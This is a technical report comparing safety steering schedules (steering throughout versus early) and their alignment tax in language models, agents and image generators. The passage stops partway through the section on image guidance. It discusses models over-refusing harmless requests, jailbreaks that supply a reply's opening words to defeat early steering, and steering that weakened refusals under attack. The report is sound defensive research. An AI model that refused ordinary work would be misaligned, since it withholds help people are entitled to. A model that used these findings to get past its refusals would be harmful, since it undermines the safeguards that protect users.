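# When to apply safety steering: the alignment tax of steering throughout compared with steering early

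## Steering, steering schedules and the alignment tax

Safety steering pushes an AI model towards safer behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Whether the model generates images, answers questions or operates software on someone's behalf, it builds its output in many small steps. The developer can steer at every step, or only at the start in the hope that the rest of the output will be safer too. The choice matters because a steered model may write worse, solve fewer problems, refuse harmless requests or run more slowly. These losses are usually called the alignment tax.

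A steering schedule specifies the steps at which steering is applied and how strong it is at each one. Steering strength is the size of the adjustment at a single step. The kind of model determines what a step is and which steps count as early.

### Three processes and their early steps

A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, starts from random noise. At each step a neural network estimates the noise in the current picture, the sampling program removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner picture goes back into the network. The early steps are those at which the picture is still mostly noise. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a way to steer this process at every step. The network makes a conditional prediction, which takes account of what the picture should show, and an unconditional one, which does not. The program then extrapolates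 from the unconditional prediction past the conditional one, by an amount set by the guidance weight. A weight of 1 means no extrapolation on the common scale, but on the paper's scale 0 does.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the prompt and the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. To avoid recomputing the past each time, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has processed. When it writes a new token, the keys determine how much attention each past token gets, and the values determine what that token contributes. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) explains this key-value cache plainly. For a language model, "early" means the first few tokens of the reply or the last tokens of the prompt,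 which the model processes just before it starts to write.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, takes an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and acts again. Each round is a turn, and the whole run is an episode. In an agent, the early steps are the opening turns and any developer instructions placed before them. But the model also writes each turn token by token, so "early" can mean the start of the episode or the start of a turn. A developer who steers the first token of every reply is steering early within each turn but throughout the episode. Anyone making a claim about early steering in agents therefore needs to specify which scale they mean.

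### Where the idea of a tax comes from

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The published version, *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), discusses ways to reduce what is lost by insisting on AI systems that share human values. The word "tax" can mislead, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page, because the term covers developers' time, extra computing and worse performance as well as money. For steering, a workable definition is the quality, capability, speed or money lost in making a model's behaviour safer.

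The early measurements of the alignment tax came from research on training language models to be assistants, although one of them really measured steering. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared test scores with and without a 4,600-word prompt before each question. The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and a developer could remove it at any time to get the original model back. On two Python coding tests, the small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a language benchmark, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly at all sizes, though formatting changes affected the score much more.

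In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers. The resulting InstructGPT models followed instructions far better but did worse on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension, common-sense inference and French-to-English translation. Mixing updates on ordinary text into the training recovered most of the losses. The model trained this way passed GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still trailed it on translation and the two reading tests. The main training run of the largest model used only 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues cared about the benchmark losses mainly because a noticeable drop in capability gives developers and customers a reason to prefer the unaligned model.

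Researchers have since applied the term to steering. *CircuitSteer* (2026), for instance, reports a "foundational-capability tax" for a method that alters a language model's internal state at several layers. When training reduces a model's capability, the loss stays in the weights for every user. Steering happens at run time, so its losses recur with each output, but the developer can weaken it, interrupt it or switch it off. The schedule is worth studying because it offers a way to lower the tax while keeping some of the steering.

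### What the tax consists of

Much of the evidence comes from activation addition, which adds a fixed steering vector to a language model's internal state. Researchers usually compute the vector by comparing the model's internal states on examples with and without the wanted behaviour.

The most obvious drawback of steering is lost capability, which can be drastic in systems that act. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steered a robot-control model towards a chosen height or speed of movement. The robot completed 71% of its tasks without steering, but under strong, constant steering its success rate fell to 27% for height and about 2% for speed. *CircuitSteer* found far milder effects in text. Strong steering changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by no more than sampling noise, and left scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics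 problems, largely intact.

Those two benchmarks may understate the harm steering does to capabilities, however. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, also saw little change on MMLU and GSM8K when they steered models at every token, but pass rates on coding and tool use dropped. Anyone steering a coding agent should therefore test it on code. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) offers a procedure for finding the largest change in behaviour that keeps losses on a set of protected capability tests within a chosen limit.

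Steering can make text less fluent even when the answers stay correct. A standard measure is perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A sharp rise after steering suggests damaged writing, but the rise can be slight. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), ordinary steering raised mean perplexity from 2.27 to 2.48 and lowered a fluency score from 4.16 to 3.98. Image generators have a similar problem with diversity, since stronger guidance improves individual images but makes them more alike. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images on which lower is better, can detect this because near-duplicates lack the variety of real images.

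At the strength that worked well against attacks, Lowet and Kurzeja's main interventions raised over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) by 10 to 18 percentage points on two tests. A developer who tests only on harmful requests will miss this increase and may even mistake the extra refusals for success, since a model that refuses everything resists every attack.

The delay and expense that steering adds depend heavily on the method. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes next-token scores from different models as the reply is written, slowed one 8-billion-parameter model from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds per reply. A budget setting cut the slowdown to about twofold and kept roughly 80% of the safety benefit. Belitsky and colleagues edit the key-value cache once, before the reply begins, and report virtually no added running cost. With classifier-free guidance, the added computation depends directly on how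 many steps are guided, because each guided step needs two network predictions instead of one.

### Continuous, front-loaded and selective schedules

Continuous steering acts at every step of a generation or every turn of an episode. For example, it might add a refusal vector to the model's internal state at each token of the reply.

Front-loaded steering acts only on the early steps, or most strongly there, and is meant to set the direction of the rest of the output. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steers only the first token. Gu and colleagues collected refusals from a safety-trained model and counted how often each token came first. Their program draws the first token of every reply from those counts, and the model generates the rest without intervention. In a sample of Llama2-7B-chat's responses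 to harmful requests, every refusal began with "I", and 96% continued with "cannot fulfill". Gu and colleagues stop after one token because longer forced openings constrain the reply too much and lower its quality.

Selective steering uses a test to choose which tokens to steer. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the model's internal state at each token already points towards the target behaviour, and steers only where it points there least. A budget sets the share of tokens that may be steered. With a budget of one fifth, about 20 tokens in a 100-token reply would be steered, and these might be bunched in the middle or scattered.

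The argument for front-loading starts from the fact that, in all three processes, each step takes the results of earlier steps as its input. A reply that begins with an apology, for example, is likely to continue as a refusal. Safety training appears to strengthen this dependence. Earlier work on "shallow safety alignment", cited by Gu and colleagues, found that models with and without safety training differ mostly in their first few output tokens. If the opening largely determines the rest of the reply, steering later steps may add little safety.

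Steering throughout a response may do harm. Belitsky and colleagues describe how repeated pushes can compound, because each one acts on a state that earlier pushes have already shifted. They call the result "oversteering". Eshraghi and colleagues add that many tokens already agree with the target, so pushing them changes behaviour very little but moves the internal state away from those that occurred in training. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that steering a subset of tokens is often enough and that too much intervention can be harmful.

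Direct comparisons give some support to steering early. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested four language models on five tasks and found that steering one to five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more capability. In the formatting tasks, the effect still showed in the final answer, after the model had worked through a mathematics problem.

The case for continuous steering is that the effect of early steering may wear off. Persistence is how much of that effect remains at later steps after steering stops, and nobody yet knows exactly what causes it. Zhu and Zhu say it could come from a lasting change in the model's internal state or from the influence of the words already written, but their experiments do not separate the two. They also call for tests on longer outputs and on tasks that need control at several stages. *Towards Steering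 without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers only a few prompt tokens. It reports that the effect can last over contexts of about a thousand tokens on one 32-billion-parameter model, but an agent's episode can run far longer.

Some jailbreaks, meaning prompts or tricks that get around a model's safety training, also make early steering difficult because they supply the first words of the reply, which early steering relies on.

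The two schedules tend to fail in different ways. When the effect of early steering wears off, the output starts safe and becomes unsafe later, so a test that checks only the opening will miss the failure. Too much continuous steering produces clumsy text, failed tasks and refusals of ordinary requests. Early steering therefore suits short outputs that mostly need the right opening. For long outputs, developers have little basis for stopping early unless they have measured whether the effect lasts at the lengths found in real use. A lower alignment tax is not enough reason to prefer a schedule, since brief steering may have a lower tax simply because it changes behaviour less. A matched-effect comparison avoids this problem by setting both schedules to produce the same change in behaviour before comparing their alignment taxes.

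### System prompts and written principles

A system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's first message, has features of both early steering and steering throughout. The developer acts only once, at the start, but the text stays in context, and the model keeps its keys and values in the cache and can use them for every later token. The prompt also keeps using resources. Askell and colleagues noted that a prompt takes up computing, memory and part of a limited context window; theirs filled more than half of an 8,192-token window.

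Prompting and activation steering work in similar ways. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering whose strength varies from token to token. Zhu and Zhu prove more narrowly that, for a single attention head with the rest of the context held fixed, a suitable shift in the state of one existing token can exactly reproduce the effect of adding one prompt token. Early steering can also leave its effect in the key-value cache, as a prompt does. Bao and colleagues say that their prompt-only vectors work mainly by editing this cache.

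Still, a prompt can lose influence while it remains in context. Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens in context, so adding text can reduce the prompt's share. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this by inserting stretches of Project Gutenberg books between a safety prompt and a jailbreak attempt. The prompt's protection shrank as the padding grew, until the prompted model resisted jailbreaks less well than an unprompted model given the same padding. Interventions applied at every token remained effective. However, these defences differed in more than their schedules, since some of the every-token interventions had been trained on a large collection of examples. Against attacks spread over several turns, the best trained interventions were more than three times as effective as a plain refusal vector, although both acted at every token. The main results come from one 4-billion-parameter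 model, and the effects were smaller and more variable in other model families.

Constitutional prompting gives the model written principles to follow, in a system prompt or elsewhere in its context. These principles can lose influence over a long agent episode. One response is to repeat them later in the context (re-injection), which brings the schedule closer to continuous steering. *Reflect* (2026) instead has the model reason about the principles after drafting an answer. This improved conformity to the principles compared with prompting beforehand alone and had no significant effect on GSM8K or MMLU, but the extra reasoning adds computation to each answer.

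Training a model on a constitution differs from steering it with one, even when the principles are worded identically. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a typical sequence. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents describing the rules. They then collected the model's answers with the constitution in its context, kept those consistent with the constitution, and trained the model to produce them without it. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning with another model judging answers against the rules. All of this computation happens before deployment. Afterwards, the principles take up no space in the context and there is no schedule to choose, but the model does not regain any capability it lost in training.

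The middle stage is a form of context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced to move a prompt's effect into the weights. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters fall between the two approaches. Lowet and Kurzeja had to train these small add-on components on about 18,000 synthetic documents, but a provider can still adjust the adapters' strength while the model runs, for example when a conversation starts to look suspicious.

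## How to compare two schedules fairly

A matched-effect comparison sets two schedules to produce the same change in behaviour and then compares what they cost. It takes four steps:

1. Fix the target behaviour and the level wanted before running anything. For example, the model should refuse 90% of a set of harmful requests, judged on whole replies.
2. Sweep the strength of each schedule separately, from zero up to the point where the text falls apart, and record behaviour and costs at every setting.
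3. Find the strength at which each schedule reaches the target, then confirm both settings on prompts that played no part in choosing them.
4. Compare the costs at those two settings: capability, fluency, over-refusal, delay and computing.

Sometimes one schedule never reaches the target. If early steering produces at most 80% refusals at any strength, the two schedules' alignment taxes can't be compared at 90%. The developer must then either steer for longer or lower the target to 80% for both schedules.

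The whole sweep is worth keeping, not just the matched point, because the curves may cross. One schedule can have fewer side effects than the other for a small change in behaviour and more for a large one. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for steering methods, though not for schedules. They compared 23 ways of making two Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers, and plotted the average of eleven side effects against how clearly the concept came through. Some activation methods beat prompting on an older benchmark that scores only the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency, but on the wider set of side effects, none of them produced a stronger effect than a written prompt without also doing more harm. The concepts were general, not safety behaviours, and the ranking of methods changed from one side effect to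 another. Even so, the comparison should include a prompt, because the better of two activation schedules may still be worse than a few sentences of instructions.

A developer can also fix the acceptable capability loss and compare how much each schedule changes the behaviour. Zhu and Zhu did this when they compared steering durations. For each duration they tried four strengths (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) and kept the one that gave the most control while preserving at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. The design is sound, but the strengths are widely spaced. When each is ten times the last, two schedules can end up at quite different distances from the 80% limit, so a finer sweep is needed to compare schedules with similar results.

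### Why equal strength is not a fair match

Comparing the two schedules at the same steering strength favors the early one. The early schedule then steers the model once, while the continuous schedule steers it hundreds of times, so the early schedule's alignment tax looks low largely because it intervenes less.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also shows that comparing performance scores alone can favor a method that hardly works. Its experiments steered models away from refusing, and counted steering as successful when the model complied with a harmful request. On one Gemma model, activation addition succeeded 30–40% of the time and lowered performance on unrelated tasks by 10–20%. Another method, which rotates the model's internal state, kept performance intact but succeeded less than 10% of the time. The paper therefore also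 compares accuracy at equal success rates, where its own method kept up to 20% more accuracy than activation addition.

The usable range of strengths also depends on which tokens a schedule steers. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the largest strength used for each choice of tokens, set by when the output became corrupted. For a Gemma model, the maximum was 50 when steering only the last prompt token and 3 when steering every token of the prompt and reply. For a Llama model, the maximums were 80 and 3. At a shared strength of 3, the continuous schedule would run at its limit and the early one at 6% of its limit or less. The number of steered tokens does not fully explain the difference, because steering every output token allowed the same maximum as steering only the last prompt token, while steering every prompt token lowered it to 5.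 A developer therefore cannot calculate a fair strength from the number of tokens and has to test a range of strengths for each schedule.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It steers a random fraction of tokens, and the best strength rose as that fraction fell, both for reducing toxicity and for inducing emotions. Eshraghi and colleagues hold the number of steered tokens and the strength at each one equal. This suits their question of which tokens to steer, but it cannot show whether steering one token is better than steering two hundred.

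Zhu and Zhu give a partial theory of the exchange rate. They consider a single attention head, the component that decides how much a new token draws on each earlier one, and hold the rest of the context fixed. Suppose a schedule adds a vector at strength λ to a set of tokens. To get nearly the same output from the head by steering just one of those tokens, the strength should be

β = λ × (total attention on all the steered tokens) ÷ (attention on the one token).

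If 128 tokens were each steered at a strength of 0.1 and all received equal attention, steering only one of them would require a strength of 12.8 to match. If that token drew half of all the attention going to the group, 0.2 would be enough. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted strength reproduced the attention head's output more closely than any other strength tried. The formula only gives a starting point for the sweep. It holds later internal states fixed, although repeated pushes change them, and a single push that perfectly imitated continuous steering might cause the same capability losses.

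### Choosing a strength under a capability budget

*How Far Can You Steer?*, by Deepanshu Raj, offers the most careful published procedure for choosing a single setting. Raj computed steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Each vector came from matched pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards more and towards less of each behaviour, which gave 56 cases.

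Raj first chose the layer to steer, judging by behaviour alone. The coefficient sets the strength of steering, and a minus sign reverses its direction. Raj steered at every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1 and found the layer where behaviour differed most between the two. Raj then tried nine coefficients between −2 and 2 at each of the nine layers around it, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. The best layers were near the middle of three of the models and about two thirds of the way up the fourth, so a layer that works in one model may be a poor choice in another.

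Raj ran capability tests only after choosing the layer, measuring how each coefficient at that layer changed accuracy on MMLU, on a set of school science questions and on a test of choosing plausible continuations. For each test, Raj used the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval, so that uncertainty counted against steering. A coefficient was allowed only if the worst of these three figures stayed within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj chose the allowed coefficient that changed behaviour most, or zero if no coefficient was both useful and within the budget. Raj then froze the setting and tested it on new questions. It passed if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and all three capability scores stayed within the budget.

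| Capability-loss budget | Cases in which some steering was allowed and useful | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The mean gain in behaviour was almost the same on new data (0.124) as in the selection stage (0.125). At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour as intended, but only 9 kept the capability loss within the limit. Some of those failures may reflect noise, since each test used about 1,500 questions or fewer and a setting passes only if there is enough confidence that the loss is under one point. A developer who wants a 1-point budget needs a larger test set. Otherwise, 3 points looks like the sensible choice for these models, since going to 5 gained little.

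All of Raj's settings steer every token from the start of the reply, so the paper provides a method but no evidence about early steering. To compare schedules with this method, a developer would run the whole selection process once for each schedule under the same budget. This should include choosing the layer, because the best layer for steering once may not be the best for steering hundreds of times.

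### How gain and loss grow with strength

Whether it is better to steer strongly once or weakly many times depends on how the gain and the loss grow with steering strength. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived that, for activation addition, alignment improves in proportion to the size of the steering vector, while helpfulness falls with its square. Halving a small vector therefore halves the alignment gain but cuts the loss of helpfulness to a quarter.

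They define alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If B₀ and P₀ are the two values without steering and r is the steering strength, their results are

alignment ≥ tanh(ar + arctanh B₀)

helpfulness ≤ P₀ ÷ [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × c × (1 + b²r²/2)]

where a, b and c depend on the model, the vector and the question. The first curve is S-shaped: it climbs in a nearly straight line through the middle and flattens out as alignment approaches 1. The second is flat at the top and bends downwards, like an upturned bowl, before falling towards zero.

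Three assumptions produce these shapes. First, for small pushes, the model's final internal state changes in proportion to r. Second, that change raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin. The odds of an aligned answer then grow exponentially with r, which gives the S-curve. Third, on unrelated questions, the push acts as random noise on the scores of the most likely answers. Some wrong answers gain and others lose, and to a first approximation these changes cancel. But because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, the gains slightly outweigh the losses, and the difference grows with the square of the push.

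Wolf and colleagues checked the assumptions and the results on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the safety-trained chat version in the opposite direction. Alignment followed the predicted S-curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to move it from negative to positive. At that strength, the probability of correct answers on three MMLU subjects had not fallen far. Scores on a Python coding test also peaked near zero steering and fell away in a rough parabola. In direct checks of the assumptions, the final state shifted in proportion to small pushes and the noise was close to normally distributed. The sizes of the effects matched less well. The alignment curves implied a slope between 0.5 and 3, but estimates from the model's internal states were roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Wolf and colleagues attributed this to estimating the slope over too wide a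 range of strengths.

The result suggests that many small pushes would do less damage than one large one, which favours spreading steering out, but it does not settle which schedule is better. The main theorems describe a single-token answer. The extension to longer answers applies steering at every step, so it does not compare schedules or allow for persistence. The helpfulness formula also gives only an upper bound on helpfulness, so the true loss can be larger.

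Small pushes are also inefficient when a model starts out almost certain to misbehave. If B₀ is −0.99, a push that would raise a neutral model's guaranteed alignment from 0 to 0.76 raises this model's only to −0.93. Doubling the push there more than doubles the gain, so one strong push may achieve what several weak ones cannot.

Other evidence gives mixed support for a loss that grows with the square of the push's size. Nguyen and colleagues measured the average squared change that steering made along directions unrelated to its target. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy across six benchmarks was lower when this change was larger, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Yang and colleagues found that some weak pushes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Random noise would not depend on direction in that way, so a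 weak push may raise or lower scores depending on its direction.

### A ten-step example

This example uses numbers made up for this report to show how much these points matter. An output has ten steps, and a push at any step raises the behaviour at that step and all later ones by the size of the push. A push at step 1 therefore counts ten times, a push at step 2 nine times, and so on down to step 10, where it counts once. The target is a total effect of 55.

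Three schedules reach a total of exactly 55. The first applies a push of 1 at every step, which gives 10 + 9 + … + 1. The second applies a single push of 5.5 at the start, which counts ten times. The third tapers, with each push equal to one seventh of its weight, so the pushes fall from 1.43 to 0.14.

| Schedule | Cost if damage is the sum of the pushes | Cost if damage is the sum of their squares |
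|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1 at every step | 10 | 10 |
| Single first push of 5.5 | 5.5 | 30.25 |
| Tapering from 1.43 to 0.14 | 7.86 | 7.86 |

If damage grows in proportion to the size of each push, the single early push does the least damage because all the steering is applied where it has the most effect. If damage grows with the square of the size, as in Wolf and colleagues' theory, the single push does by far the most damage and the tapering schedule does the least. The tapering schedule also applies most of its steering early, so the second case is an argument against concentrating all the steering in one step, not against steering early.

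A third possibility is that the damage depends on how far the accumulated pushes have moved the model at each step, which is the concern behind the "oversteering" that Belitsky and colleagues describe. Under constant steering, the accumulated shift rises from 1 at the first step to 10 at the last, and its squares add up to 385. After a single first push, the shift stays at 5.5 throughout, and its squares add up to 302.5. For the taper, the sum is about 347. Squaring now favours the single push because it applies to the accumulated shift and not to each push.

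All of this assumes that the effect of a push never fades. If it fades immediately, each push affects only its own step, so a push at step 1 leaves the other nine unsteered. If it halves at every step, constant pushes of 1 produce a total effect of about 18, and a single push at step 1 has to be about 9 to match it. That push measures 9 by size and 81 by squared size, compared with totals of 10 on both measures for constant steering. The early push has therefore lost nearly all of its advantage, even on the measure that favors it. Its effect has also fallen to about 0.02 by the final step, although the total effects are equal. The target in a matched-effect comparison should therefore include a minimum effect at the late steps as well as an average over the whole output.

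Which schedule has the lower alignment tax therefore depends on persistence and on how the tax changes with steering strength. A developer can estimate that change from the strength sweep but needs a separate test for persistence.

### The switch-off test

The switch-off test directly measures how well the effect of steering persists after steering stops. The developer steers the first k steps, lets the model continue without steering, and scores its behaviour at later positions. The developer then compares these scores with those from two baselines, one without steering and one steered at the same strength throughout. The strengths should be equal here, unlike in a comparison of alignment tax, because the test is meant to isolate the effect of stopping. If the unsteered model behaves safely at a given position in 10% of runs, the continuously steered model in 90% and the briefly steered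 one in 50%, then half of the effect remains at that position. Repeating the test for several values of k and at several distances from the switch-off point shows how quickly the effect fades and whether steering for more steps helps it last.

Zhu and Zhu's formatting tasks are a good template for such a test, because the format of the final answer appears only well after steering has stopped. One task required the answer in a box, which models tend to use for mathematical answers anyway, and the other required plain text. The plain-text task is the stronger test of persistence, because to succeed the model must depart from its usual format.

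Refusals are harder to test in this way because they are usually short, so the replies that reach 200 tokens are disproportionately ones in which steering failed. A developer who scores only those late positions will conclude that the effect faded, even though most replies ended safely much earlier. The developer can avoid this error by counting a completed refusal as safe at all later positions, or by continuing the conversation with further requests after steering has stopped.

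When an effect persists after steering stops, the words already written or traces left in the key-value cache may be carrying it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) separates these two influences. The researchers steered a model during some turns of a session, switched the steering off, and had the model choose between two options. They also had the model reprocess the same text without steering, which produced a clean cache. The preference that remained with the clean cache came from the words alone, and the difference between the preferences under the two caches measured the contribution of the hidden traces.

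A switch-off test should treat the context exactly as the deployed system will. A service may discard the cache between a user's messages and recompute it from the text when the next one arrives. If it recomputes the cache without steering, only the part of the steering effect carried by the words survives, so a test that keeps the original cache will overstate how much of the effect persists in use. An agent's software may also shorten or summarise old turns, which can remove the words themselves.

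### What each quality measure misses

Even a well-matched comparison is only as good as its cost measures, and each of the common ones has a blind spot.

Perplexity catches garbled text but not false or useless text. It can improve as a model gets worse, since stock refusals and endless repetition are easy to predict. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, settings that met the 3-point budget raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6% on average. But when Raj had the models write full replies, 12 of 288 sets of matched replies, all from the same model, contained at least one reply that had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

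Any comparison of schedules needs long, freely written replies. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU often need only a single token of output, so steering the first token and steering every token have almost the same effect. *CorrSteer* (2025) found fewer side effects on single-token tasks than on longer ones, where steering has time to accumulate. With one version of its method, 21% of the answers that changed on MMLU changed for the worse, compared with about half on a test of over-refusal, though only about 33 answers changed there. Multiple-choice tests can also mislead about behaviour. Raj's vectors for refusal worked on two-way choices, but in free writing, steering towards refusal left the refusal score slightly below its unsteered level (2.51 against 2.62 on a scale of 0 to 4).

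Choosing settings with capability tests protects only the capabilities tested. Raj's 3-point settings had passed selection on three benchmarks, yet accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, which was not one of them. That figure is based on 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. The language of the tests matters too. Yang and colleagues built their steering from English data and tried it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, the steered concept mostly appeared as strongly as it had in English, but 11 of 13 methods reduced the relevance of the answers more than they had in English.

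Counting refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry, I cannot" is especially risky for early steering, which is designed to produce such openings regardless of what follows. A classifier or human rater that reads the whole reply avoids this problem. Scores from a language model acting as judge are more flexible, but they need to be checked against human ratings, which Raj did not do. For images, FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it cannot show whether an individual picture is safe.

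The most serious gap is in safety. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that a steering method should change only what it is meant to change. They call this property specificity and test it at three levels. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robustness specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

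Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models of up to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal. Their training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, to keep the vectors from weakening legitimate refusals. The steering worked by the usual measures, since over-refusal fell in most cases, benchmark scores mostly held, and the models still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. But when they combined harmful requests with known jailbreak prompts, every method made every model less safe. Without steering, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded safely to 55% of these attacks, and steering lowered that share by 19 to 30 percentage points. The methods that reduced over-refusal the most generally also reduced safety under attack the most.

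Goyal and Daumé attribute this to how the model represents requests internally. In the Qwen model they examined, the representation of a harmful request was much closer to those of harmless requests when a jailbreak disguised it than when it was stated plainly. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests will therefore also make it more likely to answer the disguised one. They saw a similar pattern in a second task, where steering models to rely on the documents supplied with a question worked, but also made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant documents.

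These experiments pushed models towards compliance, whereas most safety steering pushes the other way. They still matter for the choice of schedule because a developer who finds that continuous steering causes over-refusal may well add a second vector that pushes back towards compliance. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering for harmless aims, not just along refusal vectors, can also weaken refusals. Each schedule therefore needs its own retest at its matched strength, covering plain harmful requests, disguised ones and harmless requests that sound dangerous. A pass under continuous steering is weak evidence that a single strong push is safe, because the single push moves the model's internal state by a different amount and at a different point in the reply.

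## Image generators: guiding every step, some steps or the early steps

Image generators provide the most detailed evidence about timing because researchers can set the guidance weight separately at every step, start each run from the same noise and score tens of thousands of finished pictures. Most of this research aims to make pictures better, not safer, so it provides much more evidence about how much a schedule reduces quality than about how well it blocks unsafe content.

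### What the guidance weight does

At each guided step, classifier-free guidance combines the network's conditional and unconditional predictions:

guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

Here w is the guidance weight. At w = 1 the unconditional terms cancel, leaving the conditional prediction. At w = 3 the prompt's effect on the prediction is three times as large. A single network can make both predictions because developers hide the label from it some of the time during training.

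The difference between the two predictions points roughly towards pictures that are easier to classify. In the idealised theory, guidance multiplies each picture's probability by the classifier's confidence in the label, raised to the power w − 1. Suppose two pictures of a dog are equally likely under the label "malamute", but a classifier would give that label a probability of 90% for one and 45% for the other. At a weight of w = 3, the first picture becomes four times as likely as the second. Guidance therefore produces more typical malamutes and few unusual ones.

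Real samplers follow this theory only approximately. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, traced simple one-dimensional data through denoising. Guidance worked by pushing samples away from the boundary between classes, where the label is ambiguous, and larger guidance weights bent their paths further.

Ho and Salimans measured the resulting trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at 128 × 128 pixels. They used FID and the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently. The table gives their weights on the common scale.

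| Guidance weight | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extrapolation) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both the Inception score and FID. More guidance keeps raising the Inception score but worsens FID, reduces variety and makes colours unnaturally saturated. Ho and Salimans warn that the loss of variety could do harm in deployed systems where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

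### From one weight to a schedule

A guidance schedule replaces the single weight with a weight w(σ) for each noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise still in the picture. Sampling starts at a high σ and ends at zero. The table gives the number of network evaluations for four schedules. It assumes that sampling takes 32 steps and that the two predictions needed for a guided step use the same amount of compute.

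| Schedule | Rule | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same weight above 1 at every step | 64 |
| Early, then stop | Weight above 1 for the first half, then 1 | 48 |
| Middle window | Weight above 1 for 6 middle steps, 1 elsewhere | 38 |
| Rising | Low weight at first, high weight at the end | 64 |

In published schedules, "early" can refer to noise level or step count, so comparing them requires checking which is meant. The two differ because samplers space their steps unevenly. In one common sampler, the noise level falls from 80 to about 2 in the first 16 of 32 steps, so steering that starts halfway through the steps begins after most of the noise has gone.

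A constant weight also doesn't affect every step equally. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) derives an exact expression for the images that guidance produces. In this expression, the excess weight w − 1 at each moment is multiplied by the rate at which the process adds or removes noise. That rate varies by a factor of roughly a hundred, so constant guidance has far more effect at the noisy end. At high guidance strengths, the paper's schedule, which corrects for this imbalance, reduced colour saturation and gave a better balance of diversity and fidelity on three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators.

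### Guidance only in the middle

The result that made the schedule a setting worth tuning came from Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*. They found that guidance did harm at the noisiest steps, helped in the middle and was largely unnecessary near the end. Their schedule is the middle window:

w(σ) = w if σ_lo < σ ≤ σ_hi, and 1 otherwise

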